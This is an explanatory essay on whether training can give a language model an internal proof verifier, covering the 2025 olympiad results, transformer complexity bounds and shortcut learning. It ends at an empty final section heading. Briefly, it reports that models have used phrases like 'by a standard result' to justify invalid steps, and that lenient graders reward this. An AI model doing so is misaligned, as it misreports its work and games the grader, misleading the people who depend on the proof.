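# Whether gradient descent can teach a language model to verify proofs internally, and what that would mean for its ability to prove theorems

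## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such models can write mathematical proofs. A proof fails if any step fails, so a model that could tell whether each step follows from what precedes it would have an obvious advantage. A model that writes proofs might contain an internal verifier, meaning a procedure in the network's weights that accepts a proof step because it follows, whatever the wording or subject. Or it might have learned only what valid proofs tend to look like. Either kind of model can write a correct proof, so a correct proof alone does not show which kind wrote it.

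The claim that training would lead to an internal verifier comes from a July 2025 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum. OpenAI had just announced that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and its researchers presented this as progress on tasks whose solutions are hard to verify. One commenter disputed that description, arguing that one can in principle verify a proof mechanically by translating it into a formal language and running the translation through a theorem verifier. The commenter concluded that the "correct" way for gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, to solve the task was to "encode some sort of internal theorem-verifier into the LLM", but added that gradient descent tends toward shortcuts and shallow solutions.

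The commenter was arguing about what olympiad success shows about a model's general ability, and the verifier was one step in that argument. The commenter reasoned from what a good solution to the task would be and offered no evidence about what any actual network contains. The two remarks are also in some tension. A verifier that works for every proof is complex, so if a simpler rule earns almost the same reward in training, a preference for shallow solutions is a reason to expect the simpler rule.

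### The olympiad result

The olympiad is an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six problems, three on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems of that year's contest and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the account given by Alexander Wei, who led the work. According to Wei, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problem statements, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the scores.

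This was OpenAI's own evaluation. Two days later Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model, whose answers the olympiad's coordinators had graded. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the competitor had not disclosed in advance. His caution applies mostly to comparisons with human contestants and between companies. OpenAI published its proofs, and according to the commentary, someone would by then have spotted an error large enough to lose points.

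In 2024 Google DeepMind scored 28 points with a more specialised effort that included AlphaProof, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check them. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, put language models well behind AlphaProof at writing proofs. Yet Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI stated that the new model used neither Lean nor code, and her colleague Noam Brown said that OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the contest. This matters for the verifier hypothesis because it means that no outside software checked the steps as the model produced its answers. Any checking happened inside the network or in text that the model wrote.

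Software could have helped in training without being present in the exam. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team, describes general-purpose training on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal verification tools. The public account gives no further detail, and in April 2026 Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) still described the training of the gold-level systems as largely undisclosed, so outsiders cannot say what kind of checking that training rewarded.

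In the announcement, Wei reported that the model "knew" it had no correct solution to the sixth problem, which hints at self-checking. Asher (2025), in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion among Lean users, took the announcement to mean that the model could check its own work much more precisely than its predecessors. This is weak evidence for an internal verifier. Brown said that the model thinks for hours, which leaves ample time to check in writing. A failed search also produces signs of failure, such as drafts that contradict one another or never reach the conclusion, and a model could report these without having verified any step. The score doesn't require a new mechanism either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that earlier systems had already come close to this level and that the gain was mainly in reliability.

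### Proofs, networks and training

A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language, and every step is an instance of a stated rule. Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle can verify that the conclusions of such a proof follow from its assumptions, as Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails to match. The kernel does not find proofs and needs no information about what the theorem means. A language model or other software can propose a proof by any method, and users still need to trust only the kernel.

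An informal proof is the kind that mathematicians ordinarily write and olympiad contestants hand in. It leaves out steps that the writer expects the reader to supply, so "this step follows" has a looser meaning than it does for a kernel. It can reasonably be taken to mean that a competent reader could expand the step into a chain of formal steps from what precedes it, without needing a new idea. In the thread that Asher opened, Alex Meiburg wrote that when a human textbook author skips details, he assumes the author has the full proof in mind, but he doesn't assume this of language models. He had seen them write "by a standard result" or "a careful inspection shows that" to justify invalid steps.

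A language model consists of layers of arithmetic operations controlled by a very large set of numbers, the weights. In one run through the layers, called a forward pass, the model takes the text so far as a sequence of tokens, transforms it layer by layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, described the olympiad system as "a next-word prediction machine". Because the number of layers is fixed, a single forward pass can carry out only so many operations in sequence, which limits the checking it can do. A model can work around this limit by generating intermediate text, a chain of thought, before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes input to later forward passes, so the text serves as working memory.

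Gradient descent sets the weights. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs on the training examples are bad. Training repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) collects the rates at which the loss changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. Each update nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Nothing in the formula refers to proofs or validity. Two sets of weights that yield the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if one contains a verifier and the other a list of tricks. Which of them training reaches then depends on other things, such as the starting weights and how easily small updates can build each procedure.

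Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of human text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and updates to the model's weights make high-scoring attempts more probable. If the model produces attempt y with probability p(y) and the grader gives it reward R(y), the basic method moves the weights along the average of R(y)∇log p(y). This method rewards each attempt as a whole, so when a proof earns full marks, any bad step the grader overlooked becomes more probable along with the rest of the proof.

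What the model learns therefore depends on the grader. Hsu told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models did very well on tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with one correct number for an answer. Brown gave the example of a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a grader only has to compare two numbers. The kernel can grade a formal proof, but a person or another model has to grade an informal one, which Brown said takes experts hours. If the grader accepts "by a standard result" where a step is missing, the model gets the same reward for the phrase as it would for an argument.

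### One flawed proof and four ways to judge it

Consider the claim that if a and b are real numbers with a² = ab, then a³ = a²b, together with this proof:

1. By assumption, a² = ab.
2. Dividing both sides by a gives a = b.
3. Multiplying both sides by a² gives a³ = a²b.

Line 2 is invalid because a may be zero. For example, a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy line 1 but not line 2. The claim is still true, and multiplying the assumption by a proves it. A model therefore has to check the step itself to catch the error, since checking whether the claim is true would not reveal it.

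In *internal translation*, the procedure that the LessWrong commenter described, the network would turn the prose into something like a formal language in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and apply rules to the result. Division would become a cancellation rule with a condition. Lean's mathematical library, for instance, allows the cancellation of a common factor only with a proof that the factor is not zero. Nothing in line 1 supplies that proof, so the check fails at line 2. This procedure makes a proof easy to verify only if the translation is right. If the network silently added the assumption a ≠ 0 while translating, as a charitable reader might, the checker would correctly approve a proof that nobody had written. Jason Rute, another participant in the Lean discussion, listed autoformalization, the automatic translation of prose mathematics into formal language,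 among the tasks that are notoriously hard to verify automatically.

*Direct checking* would not use the formal language. As the network processes line 2, its layers would combine the operation, the divisor, and whatever the earlier text establishes about that divisor, and would detect that the divisor could be zero. The verdict should be the same if the line reads "cancel the common factor". It should change if the claim begins by introducing a as the width of a rectangle, because a width is positive and the division is then valid, even though the text never states that a is not zero.

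In *written checking*, the model generates the verification as text. It might write that line 2 requires a to be non-zero, try a = 0 and b = 1, note that line 1 holds while line 2 fails, and reject the proof. The work is spread over many forward passes, and a reader can follow it. Written checking still depends on internal competence, because the network must identify that a could be zero and correctly judge that a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy a² = ab. Writing breaks a large check into small ones, each of which still takes place within one or a few forward passes.

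The remaining possibility is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answer on the training distribution by using features that correlate with validity. The three lines above are tidy, each names its operation, and the conclusion matches the claim, so a shortcut based on these features would accept them. A different shortcut might reject them because they divide by a variable, which textbooks often warn against. That verdict would be right by luck, and the same rule would wrongly reject the version with the rectangle. A rule that accepts any proof containing "≠ 0" would accept this one once someone added the irrelevant assumption b ≠ 0.

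A single network could combine all of these, using direct checks for elementary algebra, written checks for longer arguments and shortcuts for everything else. The hypothesis requires only that some procedure in the network checks proofs well enough to count as checking, even if that procedure is not a distinct module.

### What would count as an internal verifier

Internal translation and direct checking would both count as internal verification if they worked well enough to meet four requirements. Written checking alone would not count, and neither would a shortcut, even one that is accurate on familiar material.

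The procedure must be nearly sound. A sound verifier never accepts an invalid proof, and a complete one accepts every valid proof. A kernel's designers aim for strict soundness, but that is too much to expect from weights that training has adjusted by small approximate steps. A more realistic requirement is a true negative rate (the share of invalid proofs rejected) close to one, on subtle errors as well as crude ones. Completeness matters less, since a verifier that rejects some valid proofs for leaving out too much is still useful. It still matters, because a procedure that rejects everything is sound but has a true positive rate (the share of valid proofs accepted) of zero.

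Its verdicts must also not depend on wording or subject. Renaming the variables, rephrasing "divide by a" or moving the same inference from algebra to geometry should not change the verdict, so long as the logical relation between the lines stays the same. If a model fails in a field whose vocabulary it lacks, that suggests missing knowledge more than a missing verifier.

The third requirement is that the procedure work on proofs of lengths that did not occur in training. A rule for checking single steps applies equally to the second line and the two-hundredth, provided that the network can still find the earlier lines each step depends on. But if the procedure wrongly rejects one valid step in a hundred, and these errors are independent, it accepts a valid ten-step proof about 90 percent of the time and a valid hundred-step proof about 37 percent of the time. A gradual decline like this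 could come from a slightly noisy verifier, whereas a sudden collapse just beyond the longest training examples would suggest a procedure specific to those examples.

Finally, the model must use the procedure when it answers. Networks can carry information that never affects their output. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, may show that a network represents line 2 as faulty, but it cannot show that the verdict depends on this representation. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change or remove the internal component and see whether the behaviour changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Disabling the verifier should make a model that judges proofs accept line 2, and it should make a model that writes proofs more likely to continue with "dividing by a" where a could be zero.

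## Can a transformer check a proof at all?

Training can produce an internal verifier only if some setting of the weights implements one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers alternate between two operations. Attention lets each position in the text copy or average information from other positions. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector (a list of numbers) held at each position. Mathematics can address whether any weights would let such a network check proofs, without settling whether gradient descent would find them.

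### A network that checks five lines

Take a formal system with a single connective, →, read as "if … then". It has two axiom schemes, which are patterns in which any formulas may replace the letters X, Y and Z:

- K: X → (Y → X)
- S: (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))

Its only rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from P and P → Q. No axiom scheme has the form X → X, so even A → A needs a proof, and the usual one has five lines.

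| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | S, with A → A for Y and A for X and Z |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | K, with A for X and A → A for Y |
| 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | modus ponens from 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A → (A → A) | K, with A for both X and Y |
| 5 | A → A | modus ponens from 4 and 3 |

Suppose every line ends in a marker token. Attention can copy the symbols of a line into the marker's vector, one slot per symbol. Line 1 is the longest, with 33 symbols when fully bracketed, so 33 slots are enough. The network must also split each formula at its main arrow, which it can find by counting brackets, because the main arrow is the only one inside exactly one pair of brackets.

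The marker of line 5 now has to retrieve lines 4 and 3. Attention scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of its key vector with the current position's query vector. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) encodes a number x as the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 only if the numbers are equal, so a query for line 4 scores 1 against line 4 and about 0.997 against line 3.

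That small gap is enough under *hard attention*, an idealisation in which a position attends only to the best match. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads weight over all positions in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. A softmax network would have to multiply the scores by roughly 2,300 to give line 4 about a thousand times the weight of line 3. A code built from binary digits would keep the lines further apart but would need longer vectors.

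Once the markers hold the right formulas, the transformer only has to make comparisons. For line 5, the left half of line 3 must equal line 4, and the right half of line 3 must equal line 5. Axiom lines require comparisons within a single formula, since each letter of a scheme must stand for the same thing wherever it occurs. K needs one such comparison and S needs four, and the whole proof takes ten comparisons. Feed-forward steps can perform them because each slot holds a symbol coded in a few bits. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, lists every Boolean function of a fixed number of bits among the operations that feed-forward layers compute exactly.

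Each marker then records 0 if its line passed and 1 if it failed, and the final position averages these values. The proof is valid if the average is 0 and the last line matches the claim.

If we replace line 4 with A → (B → A), the new line still passes its own check because it is also an instance of K. The check fails at line 5, where the network compares line 4 with the left half of line 3 and finds B instead of A. It marks line 5 as bad, and the average rises to 1/5. Every line of the corrupted proof is still a tautology (true whatever A and B stand for), so a network that checked only whether each line was true would accept the proof. This network rejects it because line 5 does not follow from the lines it cites.

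### Proofs of any length

A network with 33 slots cannot handle a formula of 34 symbols. To describe what transformers can do on inputs of every length, theorists compare them with circuits of logic gates, using one circuit for each input length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority, and may take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows the circuit to count. The class without majority gates, AC0, is provably smaller.

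*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results that place a fixed-depth transformer in TC0. The usual argument replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. Averaging over n positions is the operation that needs majority gates. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so stacking these circuits still gives constant depth. This bound assumes the network uses about log n bits per number, roughly enough to write down a position in the text. If the precision stays constant as the input grows, the network is limited to AC0.

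Conversely, transformers with about log n bits of precision can solve every problem in TC0 if the width of their vectors can grow polynomially with the input length. In practice, developers fix this width when they build a model. If proof checking is in TC0, fixed depth is therefore no obstacle, but that alone doesn't determine how wide the network must be.

Logicians call proof systems like the one above Frege systems. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves a TC0 bound for simplified proof checking, in which every permitted inference is an edge in a known graph and a proof is a path through it. A circuit can look up all the path's edges at once and combine the results with an AND gate. Frege proofs contain formulas instead of edges, so checking them takes a little more work. The bound for them below is derived from the definitions, not quoted from an existing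 theorem.

The circuit counts brackets to find the nesting level of every symbol, and uses the levels to identify the parts of each formula. It then compares all pairs of equally long stretches of text in parallel. A proof with n symbols has fewer than n³ such pairs, so the number of gates stays polynomial. A line passes if it fits an axiom scheme or follows by modus ponens from a pair of earlier lines, and an OR gate can combine all these possibilities. A final AND gate checks that every line passes. The circuit's depth doesn't grow with n, so checking Frege proofs is in TC0.

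The circuit tries every pair of earlier lines, so it would work even if the proof had no citations. Citations reduce the number of gates but don't change the complexity class. If the writer also notes the nesting level beside each symbol, the circuit can check each level against its neighbours instead of counting, which puts proof checking in AC0.

### What a fixed number of layers probably cannot do

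The checker compares formulas without working out whether they are true. Suppose instead that a step claims a long formula is true when A is true and B is false. The value of the outermost connective depends on the values inside it, which depend on those further in. According to *Quantified Propositional Logspace Reasoning* (2008), evaluating formulas with a constant level of nesting is complete for AC0, so every problem in AC0 reduces to it. With unlimited nesting, evaluation is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with polynomially many two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. If a fixed-depth transformer could evaluate every nested formula, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

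Tracing connections in a graph appears to be harder still. A proof might establish a few hundred implications in no particular order, among them A₁ → A₂, A₂ → A₃ and so on up to A₁₀₀, and then conclude A₁ → A₁₀₀. To confirm that step, a checker has to find a path through the implications. This problem, directed graph connectivity, is complete for the class NL, which contains NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems that transformers cannot solve if they must answer immediately, unless NL equals TC0. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, is an open question. The limits on transformers therefore depend on conjectures that are standard but unproven.

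With extra layers, a network can join A₁ → A₂ and A₂ → A₃ into A₁ → A₃, then join two-step links into four-step links, doubling its reach each round. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a depth proportional to log n is enough for graph connectivity and for recognising any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Their network repeats the same block of middle layers more often as the input gets longer.

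The 2025 paper also calculates limits for models of realistic size. A 32-layer transformer can decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 vertices and recognise regular languages on strings of up to 107 symbols. At 80 layers, the limits rise to 2.1 billion vertices and 440,000 symbols. An 80-layer model could therefore, in principle, follow any chain of implications that a mathematician would write down, so the asymptotic limit matters less for large models than it first appears. A constant-depth model would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to achieve the same effect.

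### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal show that each token in a chain of thought can stand for one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The token records what the machine writes and where it moves. To read the tape, the network adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote.

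How much this adds depends on the length of the chain. A number of tokens proportional to log n leaves the model inside TC0. A linear number lets it simulate any finite-state machine, and a quadratic number lets it decide directed graph connectivity. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, though Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

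The results depend on assumptions about attention and precision. In *unique* hard attention, a position attends to a single best match, and in *averaging* hard attention, it averages over all positions tied for the best score.

| Layers | Tokens written before the answer | Attention | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Unique hard | Any rational numbers | Only problems in AC0 |
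| Fixed | None | Softmax or averaging hard | Constant | Only problems in AC0 |
| Fixed | None | Softmax or averaging hard | About log n bits | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | None | Averaging hard | About log n bits | Includes regular languages and graph connectivity |
| Fixed | About log n | Softmax | About log n bits | Only problems in TC0 |
| Fixed | About n | Averaging hard | About log n bits | Includes regular languages, within roughly quadratic time |
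| Fixed | Polynomial in n | Averaging hard | About log n bits | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results for depth and for longer chains also assume slightly non-standard versions of normalisation, the step that rescales vectors between operations. The construction for chains also stops each position from attending to itself. The TC0 upper bound covers softmax attention, the kind that real models use.

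*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a task that requires tracing a chain of links. For a transformer of any fixed depth with weights of logarithmic precision, there is a distribution of problems on which the average reward stays a constant distance below the maximum if the model must answer at once or after any constant number of written steps. A single-layer transformer can get arbitrarily close to full reward if it writes out the chain.

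*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that because each token comes from one shallow pass, any accuracy on a task above what a shallow circuit can reach must depend on the content of the chain of thought. A fixed-depth model can therefore verify a proof step internally only if checking that step is a shallow computation. Deeper checks have to be written out. Checking is somewhat easier for a model that is writing a proof, because the proof itself is text and the model can check each line as it goes, without having to judge the whole argument in one pass.

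Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, and they are a poor guide to how well a trained model will do. Planning is a neighbouring task, where a plan is a list of actions meant to reach a goal. In a standard planning language, checking a plan is in P, while generating one is complete for PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) warns against expecting this difference to carry over to how well transformers do at one task relative to the other.

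### The cost of leaving steps out

So far the proofs have contained every step. Adding detail can make a proof easier to check, and in a precise sense, enough detail makes checking almost trivial. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2011) studies proof systems whose verifiers are NC0 circuits. These circuits have constant depth and gates with a bounded number of inputs, so each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

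Such a circuit is too weak to combine all its local checks into one verdict, so the definition instead has it take a purported proof and output a statement. It must be able to output every true statement of the given kind and no false ones. For example, the statement might be that a string of bits contains at least one 1. The proof consists of the string and a running record of whether a 1 has appeared so far, with the record fixed at 0 before the first bit and at 1 after the last. At each position, the circuit checks the record against the previous entry and the current bit. It copies the bit if they agree and outputs a 1 if they don't. The output therefore always contains a 1, and each output bit depends on at most three bits of the proof.

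The same trick works for a much harder problem. Evaluating a circuit laid out on a grid is complete for P, so it probably needs many steps in sequence. But if the proof supplies the value on every wire, a verifier can check each gate separately, and Beyersdorff and colleagues give an NC0 proof system for this problem. Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, has a proof system that an AC0 circuit can verify. The proof is a complete record of a Turing machine checking the solution. Successive snapshots of the machine differ only near the position where it is working, so the verifier compares small neighbouring pieces.

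Strings that consist of a block of 0s followed by a block of 1s are easy to recognise, but they have no NC0 proof system. The switch from 0 to 1 may occur only once, and local verifiers, which each read only a few bits of the proof, cannot jointly determine where it occurs. A transformer does not have this particular limitation, because attention can gather information from the whole text.

Every error in a fully written proof also has a location. *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024) uses this fact to define the search problem of finding a mistake in a purported Frege proof of a contradiction. Because the system is consistent, the proof must contain a mistake, and that claim has the form "there is a mistake at symbol 1, or at symbol 2", and so on. A marker like the one at line 5 in the worked example gives such a location. An informal proof that skips a step may leave out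 the place where the error would be visible.

Real proof assistants fall between these extremes. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and its proof is a term that must have that type. Checking a proof is therefore a form of type checking, which compilers use to confirm that a function receives the kind of data it expects. In *Transformers Are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer that type-checks programs in Mini-Husky, a small language they designed to resemble C and Rust.

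Their network first builds the program's syntax tree from the bottom up, one level of nesting per round. It then finds which parts of the program can refer to each definition, and uses attention to link every name to the definition it refers to. After inferring the types that the programmer left out, it compares each actual type with the expected one and reports every mismatch at the token that caused it. For a program of L tokens with nesting depth D, in which type inference takes H rounds, the number of layers and the vector width grow in proportion to log L + D + H. The number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) stays constant. The construction uses averaging hard attention and simplified position codes, and it ignores normalisation.

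The result is encouraging for internal verification, since D and H are usually small in readable code even when L is large. To make the proof manageable, Zhai and colleagues wrote the checker in a purpose-built language whose basic operations each correspond to an attention or feed-forward step. They also proved that a recurrent network, which reads the text one token at a time and keeps a summary, needs memory that grows in proportion to L, whereas a transformer can use attention to look up the original definition instead of storing it.

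The analogy between Mini-Husky and Lean is limited because Mini-Husky requires types to match exactly, whereas Lean's kernel treats two terms as equal if computing them gives the same result. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 can therefore be the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, and the kernel does the addition. Someone could define a function that runs for millions of steps and prove a statement about its value with the same word. No fixed polynomial in the length of the proof bounds the work the kernel may have to do. A network that translated prose into Lean's language internally would still have to do this computation, and neither fixed depth nor a short chain of thought would be enough in every case.

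An informal proof can leave the reader to do a search as well as a computation. Suppose a proof includes the claim that 8,633 is clearly not prime. If the writer adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the reader has one multiplication to check. Without the factors, a reader who tries each prime in turn will fail 23 times before reaching 89. In general, a checker that reaches a gap has to decide whether some chain of steps would fill it, which is much like looking for a proof.

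Knowledge stored in the weights can shorten that search. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* considers a network that has memorised the graph of valid inferences during training, so it can check a step by looking up an edge. A model that has learned many lemmas might check a jump of twenty formal steps in the same way, provided the jump matches a lemma it knows and the lemma's conditions hold. The earlier proof that divided by a used a familiar cancellation rule, but the rule's condition was missing. A network that retrieves the rule without checking the condition would approve that step in a single pass.

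## Would gradient descent find a proof checker or settle for shortcuts?

The checkers described so far have weights that someone chose by hand, and training from random weights may never arrive at similar ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass with what trained transformers do. Predictions that a task would be easy held up much worse than predictions that it would be hard, because they tend to rest on handcrafted constructions that training may not find. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is in TC0, so the circuit bound does not rule it out, but the small transformers trained on it in the study could not even fit their training data.

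### Learning from correct proofs alone

When a model trains only on correct proofs, next-token training raises the probability of the token the writer chose and lowers that of every other token, which is a weak form of rejection. But many of the rejected tokens would also have begun a valid step. After a² = ab, a writer could multiply by a, subtract ab or factor, and a given textbook shows only one of these. A low probability therefore means that a continuation is unusual, and an unusual continuation can still be valid.

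Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem along these lines. Their learner is given a list of candidate sets of true statements but isn't told which candidate is right. It sees true statements one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given language model would produce any particular statement. After each new statement it guesses whether the model produces only true ones, and it succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. This is possible exactly when the learner could identify the right candidate from true statements alone. Dana Angluin had already shown that few collections of candidates allow that.

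For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown number are. The model asserts them all. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the learner guesses that the model errs, which it must do eventually, since statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the learner guesses this again, moves on to statement 3, and continues forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the model was right all along, but the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

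If the learner also sees false statements marked as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains a method from Gold's 1967 work that identifies the right candidate. The learner puts the candidates in order and always uses the first one that fits all the labels so far. A label eventually contradicts each wrong candidate ahead of the right one, so the learner switches candidates only finitely many times. In the numbered example, one statement marked false is enough to show that the model errs.

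In this theory, learning to generate valid examples is easier than learning to judge them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, a learner that sees only members of one of the sets can eventually produce only new members of that set. So a model could in principle learn to write valid proofs from examples without learning to tell whether someone else's proofs are valid.

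The imitation argument is weaker for formal proofs. If a logical language's rules come from a known finite list, the learner has only finitely many candidate languages to consider. It can always pick a smallest candidate that contains everything it has seen, and it will settle on the right one. Real training data also include identified errors, such as fallacious proofs that textbooks print as warnings and mistakes that people correct on forums. Reinforcement learning adds failed attempts with low scores, and some developers train a model to score proofs directly, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2. The argument therefore applies to imitating correct proofs, which is only part of how developers train current models.

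### How much error a shortcut leaves

Even when the training data include labeled invalid proofs, a shortcut may fit the data before a checker forms. Let y be 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, and let p be the probability of validity that the network calculates from an internal score. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to that score is p − y, so every component that contributes to the score receives a gradient proportional to this error.

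At the start, p is about one half, so the error is also about one half on every proof. Suppose a shortcut judges 99 percent of the proofs correctly and the network has become 99 percent confident in it. The error is then 0.01 on the proofs the shortcut gets right and 0.99 on the others, for an average of about 0.02. A partly built checker would receive about a twenty-fifth of the push it would have received at the start. The checker still develops, but more slowly, and half of the remaining push comes from the 1 percent of proofs that the shortcut gets wrong.

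*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar competition in a task that resembles following a chain of implications. Given an undirected graph, the network must determine whether a path connects each pair of vertices. The paper uses a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the previous ones. With L layers, this transformer can handle paths of up to 3^L edges, because each layer can join three stretches of path. The paper proves that it can't handle longer paths if its weights are non-negative.

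Under an additional symmetry assumption, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines edges into longer paths, which solves the task. The other uses only the number of edges at each vertex (its degree) and tends to predict a connection between two vertices of high degree. In a one-layer model, both parts grew stronger for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, since either one raises the score of easily connected pairs. After that, the outcome depended on the data. Disconnected graphs penalised the degree-based part for predicting connections that did not exist. Connected pairs too far apart for the network to trace favoured it, because only that part could raise their score.

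Ye and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary two-layer transformers. After training on random graphs with 20 vertices, the transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs consisted of two separate ten-vertex chains. Two layers should be able to handle these chains, which are only nine edges long. The transformers did generalise to the chains when the training set left out graphs with paths of more than nine edges, though including a small share of such graphs did no harm. Training data could also be too easy. One-layer models that could have handled paths of three edges generalised poorly after training on paths of at most two.

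So training can strengthen a shortcut early on and weaken it later, as long as the data keep including examples where the shortcut fails. But if a proof step is too hard to check in one forward pass and the model has to judge it without writing anything, training on that step may strengthen a shortcut, because guessing from appearance is then the only way to reduce the loss. This is only an analogy, because the theory relies on a symmetry between vertices that sentences in a proof don't have.

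### Tasks that give almost no early gradient

A shortcut starts paying off as soon as the network picks up one useful feature. Some correct procedures are useless until nearly all of their parts are in place. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, measure this with the *globality degree*. Let X be an input of n tokens with label Y, let X[S] be the tokens at a set of positions S, and let P̂ be the count of each token in the whole input. The globality degree is the size of the smallest set S for which

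I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

for some constant c. The mutual information I is the average amount by which knowing those tokens and counts reduces the uncertainty about the label. Put simply, the globality degree is the least number of tokens one must see, besides the overall counts, to predict the label detectably better than chance.

A model can do well on a reasoning task without having solved it if the task has a low globality degree. Abbe and colleagues generated random sets of 24 implications among 24 statements and trained a transformer to decide whether one statement led to another. Its accuracy passed 80 percent after about 2,000 training steps. It classified every connected pair correctly, but only about 60 percent of the unconnected pairs. A rule that answers "not connected" only if no implication starts from the first statement, or none arrives at the second, would be right about 82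 percent of the time. Almost all of the model's "not connected" answers were for such pairs, so it was apparently using the number of implications into and out of each statement. On graphs made of cycles, where these counts don't distinguish connected pairs from unconnected ones, it always answered "connected" and scored 50 percent, even when the path had only two edges.

The *cycle task* removes this clue. The graph has 2n vertices, all on cycles, so they have equal degrees. Half the time the graph is a single cycle of length 2n, with the two vertices in question n edges apart. Otherwise it is two cycles of length n, with one of the two vertices on each. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, because they are too few to complete a small cycle or connect the two vertices. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

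For transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model still failed at n = 7 and above after 100,000 training steps, which covered about 51 million graphs. A lack of depth is unlikely to explain this, because the model had six layers and the graph for n = 7 has only 14 vertices.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer of polynomial size with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that gradient descent fails to beat chance by a useful margin on a variant of the cycle task, where the graph has either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n. The proof relabels the graph in ways that leave the distribution of inputs unchanged but change the correct answers. The many resulting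 targets are almost uncorrelated with one another, so the gradient contains almost no information about which one the network should learn.

The theorem assumes random starting weights, so it does not apply to a model already trained on other text. Adding easier examples can also help. When the training set contained equal shares of cycle sizes 2 to 7, the model began to beat chance on size 7 within 30,000 steps. This is consistent with the conjecture, since small cycles lower the mixture's globality degree.

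### What a scratchpad changes

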